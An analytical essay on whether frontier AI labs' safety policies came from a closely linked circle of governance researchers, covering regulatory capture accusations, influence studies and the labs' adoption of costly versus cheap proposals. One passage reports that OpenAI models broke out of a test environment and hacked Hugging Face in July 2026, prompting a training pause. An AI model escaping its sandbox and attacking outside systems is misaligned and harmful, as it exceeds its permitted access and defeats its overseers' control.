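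It is surprising that Amodei thanks Dafoe, who leads policy work at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. Dafoe may have helped only as a favor to someone he had known for years. But Amodei calls in the essay for rules that would bind both companies, so Google DeepMind also had an interest in its content. Amodei does not say who suggested what, and he also thanks several people from outside the field, including the journalist Matt Yglesias.

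Amodei also thanks Buddy Shah, who was the first chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei describes the trust as an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The founders designed the trust to choose a growing share of the company's directors, and eventually a majority.

The first five trustees, announced in 2023, were:

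- Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective altruist projects
- Matheny of RAND
- Christiano of the Alignment Research Center

Matheny and Christiano had studied the risks of AI for years, and the other three came from organizations that effective altruists ran or admired. Matheny left that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in 2024 for his government job. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so a like-minded group could stay in charge indefinitely. This protects the trust from shareholders who care only about profit, but it does little to bring in people who disagree with the founders.

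On paper, the trustees are much more powerful than METR because they can replace directors. But unlike METR, they do most of their work in private.

### People who left

Some OpenAI researchers decided they could do more elsewhere. Jan Leike, who co-led the "Superalignment" team on controlling AI much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 after long disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. In his parting message, he told colleagues he was counting on them to change the company's culture. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

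Brundage left in October 2024 on better terms. He had come to find OpenAI's limits on what he could publish too restrictive, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also wanted to be less biased, and to sound less biased, because people often dismiss warnings from AI companies as hype.

Brundage's last job at OpenAI was to advise its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI. He concluded that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready. He wrote that he had already told OpenAI's leaders a good deal about the gaps, and that they would probably not dispute his conclusion. OpenAI broke up his team when he left. Rosie Campbell, a team member who had worked on subjects such as dangerous-capability evaluations, resigned soon afterwards because she could no longer see a place for her work. Obsolete's *End of an Era*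 called Brundage one of the last of OpenAI's old guard on safety and governance.

Brundage now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that tries to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal, according to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*. In 2020, while working at OpenAI, he had recommended studying such audits, and he evidently thought he could do more to promote them from outside the company.

### Scarce experts or a closed circle?

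The innocent explanation for these connections is that hardly anyone else knew the subject. In his review of 2021, Garfinkel thanked people who had retrained, moved across the world or given up better-paid careers to work on AI governance. A lab that wanted an expert on dangerous-capability evaluations in 2021 had perhaps a few dozen people to choose from, most of whom knew one another. It was sensible to hire them and to ask them to join boards.

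A more suspicious explanation is that one funder's friends and grantees proposed the policies, wrote them for the companies, and advised or staffed the bodies that checked them. Even if everyone involved was honest, their agreement is weaker evidence for the policies because they did not reach it independently. These ties also left fewer experts who could criticize a lab without criticizing a friend or former colleague.

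Both explanations are largely true. Open Philanthropy had paid to train many of the experts, so any lab that hired one was likely to get someone with ties to the funder. But people in this circle wanted different things. Brundage warned in 2024 that a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage developers to neglect safety and might make an attack on Taiwan more likely. Amodei, who had signed the 2018 report with him, wants democracies to stay ahead.

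## Would the companies have taken these positions anyway?

Researchers who moved to the labs could have brought these ideas with them, but the labs might have reached similar positions on their own. They had commercial reasons to, since selling access to a model makes money and supporting mild rules can prevent stricter ones. The labs also helped produce some of the research they later acted on. Governments were already licensing dangerous products long before researchers at Oxford began to worry about AI.

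### Commercial interest

AI companies now make a lot of money by charging for access to their models. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025. A company with that much revenue at stake would probably keep its best models private even if it had never encountered the idea of structured access.

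Strict rules can also suit a large company, because much of the cost of complying doesn't depend on a company's size. A compulsory audit costing $10 million would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but less than 0.02% at Anthropic. Rules that require developers to monitor users or withdraw dangerous models also favor companies that sell access to their models over those that publish the weights.

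Commercial interest explains controlled access and Anthropic's support for chip controls fairly well. It explains less well why labs test for dangerous capabilities, since they could have sold access without testing. The tests may reassure big customers, but a customer such as a bank has little reason to ask whether a chatbot could copy itself to another computer.

### Politics

A lab that expects regulation has a reason to propose rules first. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they would have no new costs while their competitors would have to catch up. California's SB 53 fits this description well because it required large developers to publish safety frameworks, which the frontier labs already had.

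In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke (2026) asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings that September. She suggested political goals before the midterm elections and money from their expected stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The stock market motive is less convincing, because a warning that the government may need to block a company's product advertises the product's power but also gives investors a reason to stay away.

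Political motives explain OpenAI's record on licensing, which roughly followed the mood in Washington, better than they explain Anthropic's. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws even though this annoyed the White House. A company that only wanted to please the government would not have done that. One could answer that Anthropic was courting the next government instead, but an explanation that broad would cover anything a lab might do, so it explains very little.

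### Influence in the other direction

When a lab agrees with outside researchers, it may be agreeing with ideas it helped develop. OpenAI published some of the first good data on computing power, helped pay for the report on the windfall clause, and employed Jack Clark when he co-wrote the paper on regulatory markets. METR could not do its work without free use of the labs' models.

A company can have this kind of influence without changing anyone's mind. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them. Other interviewees mentioned advisory board seats and endowed professorships. A researcher in AI ethics recalled asking a group of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

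In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much the companies dominate the field. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half of the paper and half of its citations.

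The universities wrote about two thirds of the safety papers, but other researchers cited the companies' work far more often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release, and only 4% of their papers dealt with risky areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

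Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, the belief that research should prioritize threats to human survival. They trace this belief partly to Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Many academic critics of effective altruism similarly complain that worry about future catastrophes draws attention away from harms companies are causing now.

The numbers don't support the commercial half of this explanation very well. Only 6% of the papers from universities, which don't sell chatbots, dealt with those areas of everyday use. Strauss and colleagues could reply that academics lack data on how people use the products, and that the ideology has spread to universities too. But then the gap would not show the effect of the companies' incentives.

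The study also provides little evidence about who came up with these policies. Most of what it calls governance research is technical, and GovAI, Oxford and Cambridge are not in the sample. Strauss and colleagues cite the 2023 paper on frontier regulation as an example of corporate research, although only seven of its 24 authors worked at the five companies. Their figures are better evidence that the labs lead the technical work on which safety policies depend. An official checking whether a test for dangerous capabilities works will probably rely on research by a company that has to pass it.

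### Older rules for other industries

The labs and the researchers could both have borrowed from existing rules and practices in other fields. When Amodei asked for binding rules in June 2026, he compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Banks check their customers' identities, accountants audit public companies, and governments have controlled weapons exports for generations, so a competent lawyer at a lab in 2023 could have quickly listed most of these options.

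Precedent from other regulated industries explains the general form of the policies well, and is nearly enough on its own to explain licensing, but it doesn't explain the details. Anthropic's first scaling policy, for example, more or less called for the company to strengthen its security once a model could rent a server and copy itself onto it. Drug regulation has no counterpart to this idea, which came from ARC Evals.

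### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they cover instead of the public. In the best-known version, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies ask for strict rules, such as licences, to keep newcomers out. Later scholars also use the term for cases where companies get rules weakened. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials have to ask those companies how the technology works.

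David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark, whose post had prompted this, called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

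Sacks has repeated the charge since. In August 2026 he said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. After Amodei's essay of November 30, he argued that the proposals would impose fixed costs that big labs can absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses use (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Miller's *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the Washington Examiner, similarly accused Amodei of building a "protective moat" and argued that the next breakthroughs were more likely to come from small companies.

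Aidan Gomez also makes this charge. He runs Cohere, a Canadian competitor that sells AI to banks and governments. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but says the leading labs want to form a "cartel" to write them. He compares this to the market for credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three firms official status as bond raters, without publishing how others could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. There were still only three such firms 25 years later, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis.

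Gomez also has a commercial interest in this, and Cohere is less of an outsider than he suggests. It copied much of OpenAI's approach to controlled access, and the head of its research arm signed the 2023 paper on frontier regulation. But his comparison is a good one. A month later, Anthropic's leaked bill proposed letting labs choose and pay their own evaluators.

Supporters of open models have been less direct. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia led a public letter in favor of open-weight models. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed it. Nvidia sells chips to people who run such models, so Huang has an interest too.

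According to Kahn, Sacks made his "DMV" remark in response to a long post on X in which Amodei defended Anthropic against criticism from the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading labs and help smaller competitors. Both big California bills exempted small developers, and he wants the toughest tests to apply only to the best models. Slowing the leaders would also give everyone else time to catch up. Amodei added that open models don't spread power as widely as people hope, because whoever has the most chips can still do the most with them.

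Amodei has the stronger argument about small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American companies make frontier systems, and a law that covers only those companies costs a startup nothing. Sacks's objection applies better to a company that has just grown large enough for the law to cover it and must compete with labs a hundred times its size. His objection would also become stronger if the exemptions shrank. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, and a legislature that acted on this worry would have to regulate many more developers.

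However, Amodei's claim to be helping challengers clearly doesn't hold for Chinese companies, which make the best open models, because he wants to deny them chips.

Critics of regulation can misuse the charge of regulatory capture too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, is named for the tactic of warning about capture to avoid being regulated. Sacks's remedy is for the federal government to require less of AI companies, which many of them would welcome. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is sceptical of a central AI regulator, partly because of capture, but concedes that large technology companies have more often exploited existing rules than asked for new ones to keep competitors out.

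### What studies of corporate influence have found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

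| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks people discuss | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One thought that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept newcomers out. The other said that AI companies did not yet have a business worth protecting, which was reasonable in early 2024 but is not true of Anthropic now.

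One think tank executive cited scaling policies as an example of agenda-setting, because legislators tend to start from what companies already do. So even scaling policies, the idea that most plausibly came from outside researchers, may have served the labs' purposes once the labs adopted them.

Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and the experts may have named some channels only because they were on the list. Most did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei also worked at RAND, which Jason Matheny led, and the acknowledgments include Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The study therefore comes partly from the circle whose influence is in question, though its treatment of the labs does not seem lenient.

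In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 known patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles about four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples. Attempts to shape the debate, usually by arguing that regulation stifles innovation, were among the most common.

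The researchers' choice of events probably made some difference, since companies spent much of the AI Act negotiations trying to weaken the bill. The articles are also evidence only of what companies tried to do, not of whether they succeeded. One of the researchers told the University of Edinburgh, in *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, that they could not show that attempts at capture had reduced citizens' influence.

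Both studies suggest that AI companies have mostly pushed for weaker rules, which is close to the opposite of what Sacks says. But both describe the years before 2026, the year the labs began asking for much stronger rules.

### Did the idea come before the lab's interest?

Dates can rule out some claims about influence. The table gives the earliest clear sign of each idea in the research and at the companies, which often predates the idea's name.

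| Idea | Researchers | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Bostrom's book, 2014 | OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 |
| Structured access | Report on malicious use, 2018 | Already selling remote access to simpler AI by 2018 |
| Compute governance | Report on malicious use, 2018 | The same report, with three authors from OpenAI |
| Scaling policies | ARC Evals, 2023 | Anthropic, September 2023 |
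| Licensing of frontier AI | Paper of July 2023, with an earlier draft | Altman's Senate testimony, May 2023 |

The windfall clause and scaling policies are the only ideas that researchers clearly proposed before the labs did. No lab signed the windfall clause, and Anthropic credited scaling policies to ARC Evals. Proposing an idea first shows only that researchers could have influenced a lab, and Anthropic may have chosen scaling policies because they suited the company. Researchers may also have influenced positions that companies already held, for example by helping persuade them to keep selling access to their models when customers and competitors wanted open models.

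### Did companies without these ties adopt it too?

If companies with no links to the researchers adopted a policy on their own, the links were probably not necessary. By this test, controlled access is not evidence of influence, because Cohere and AI21 Labs started selling access to their models soon after OpenAI did, without any government asking them to.

Safety frameworks are better evidence that ties to governance researchers mattered. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the labs with the closest ties, all published theirs before the Seoul summit in May 2024. Most other companies published theirs only after governments had persuaded them to promise to. The three labs were also under some pressure, because the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in 2023, but their frameworks came earlier and were more detailed than those commitments required.

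The comparison is imperfect because companies copy one another. In his November essay, Amodei says that when job candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. This account flatters Anthropic, and he gives no examples. But if he is right, a researcher who persuades one lab may indirectly persuade several, and a company with no ties to Oxford could still be acting on an idea from there.

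### Did the labs keep it when it became expensive?

A promise that is easy to keep is weak evidence that a company believes in it. The labs dropped several promises once they became hard to keep, including OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's general commitment to pause. Both companies may have been sincere at the start, but their commitment to these promises was not strong enough to withstand competitive pressure.

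In at least one case, though, a framework of the kind ARC Evals proposed seems to have constrained a lab. OpenAI stopped parts of its AI training for two weeks in July 2026, after its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Any company might stop work after an accident like that, if only on its lawyers' advice. But Kahn reports that OpenAI also justified its new controls by saying that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "critical" hacking risk under the company's own safety framework.

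Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. It kept Mythos Preview from most customers for two months, but its revenue still grew quickly that summer, so it could afford the restriction. A sacrifice that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be a better test of his claim.

### Did the costlier ideas fail more often?

Comparing ideas from the same people helps separate the merits of an idea from the influence of its authors. If labs listened because they trusted a researcher, they should have taken that person's advice about as often when it was hard to follow as when it was easy.

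| Proposed by | Cheaper idea | Costlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Shevlane | Sell access through a service: normal for the best models | Let outside researchers study a model's inner workings: they were still asking in late 2023 |
| Cullen O'Keefe, with others | Safety standards for frontier models: mostly in the labs' frameworks | Windfall clause: no lab signed |
| ARC Evals | Tests for dangerous capabilities: all three labs run them | Stop if safeguards are not ready: Anthropic dropped its general promise |
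| Miles Brundage, with others | Red teams: OpenAI set up a program | Outside audits: OpenAI backed a federal requirement six years later |

In all four pairs, the cheaper idea did better. The windfall clause is the most telling case, because O'Keefe worked at OpenAI for more than four years and could argue for it in person. But four pairs is a small sample, and some of the expensive ideas had other problems. A lab that pauses alone may fall behind, for example, which is a reason to doubt the policy apart from its cost.

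The pattern fits companies picking what suits them from a list researchers wrote. Without the list, the labs would still have sold access to their models, but they might not have agreed on what to test for. The expensive ideas are also starting to return as proposals that would bind every lab. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and said each lab should have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold, according to VandeHei and Allen. That is close to what ARC Evals suggested in 2023, except that OpenAI's competitors would have to stop too.
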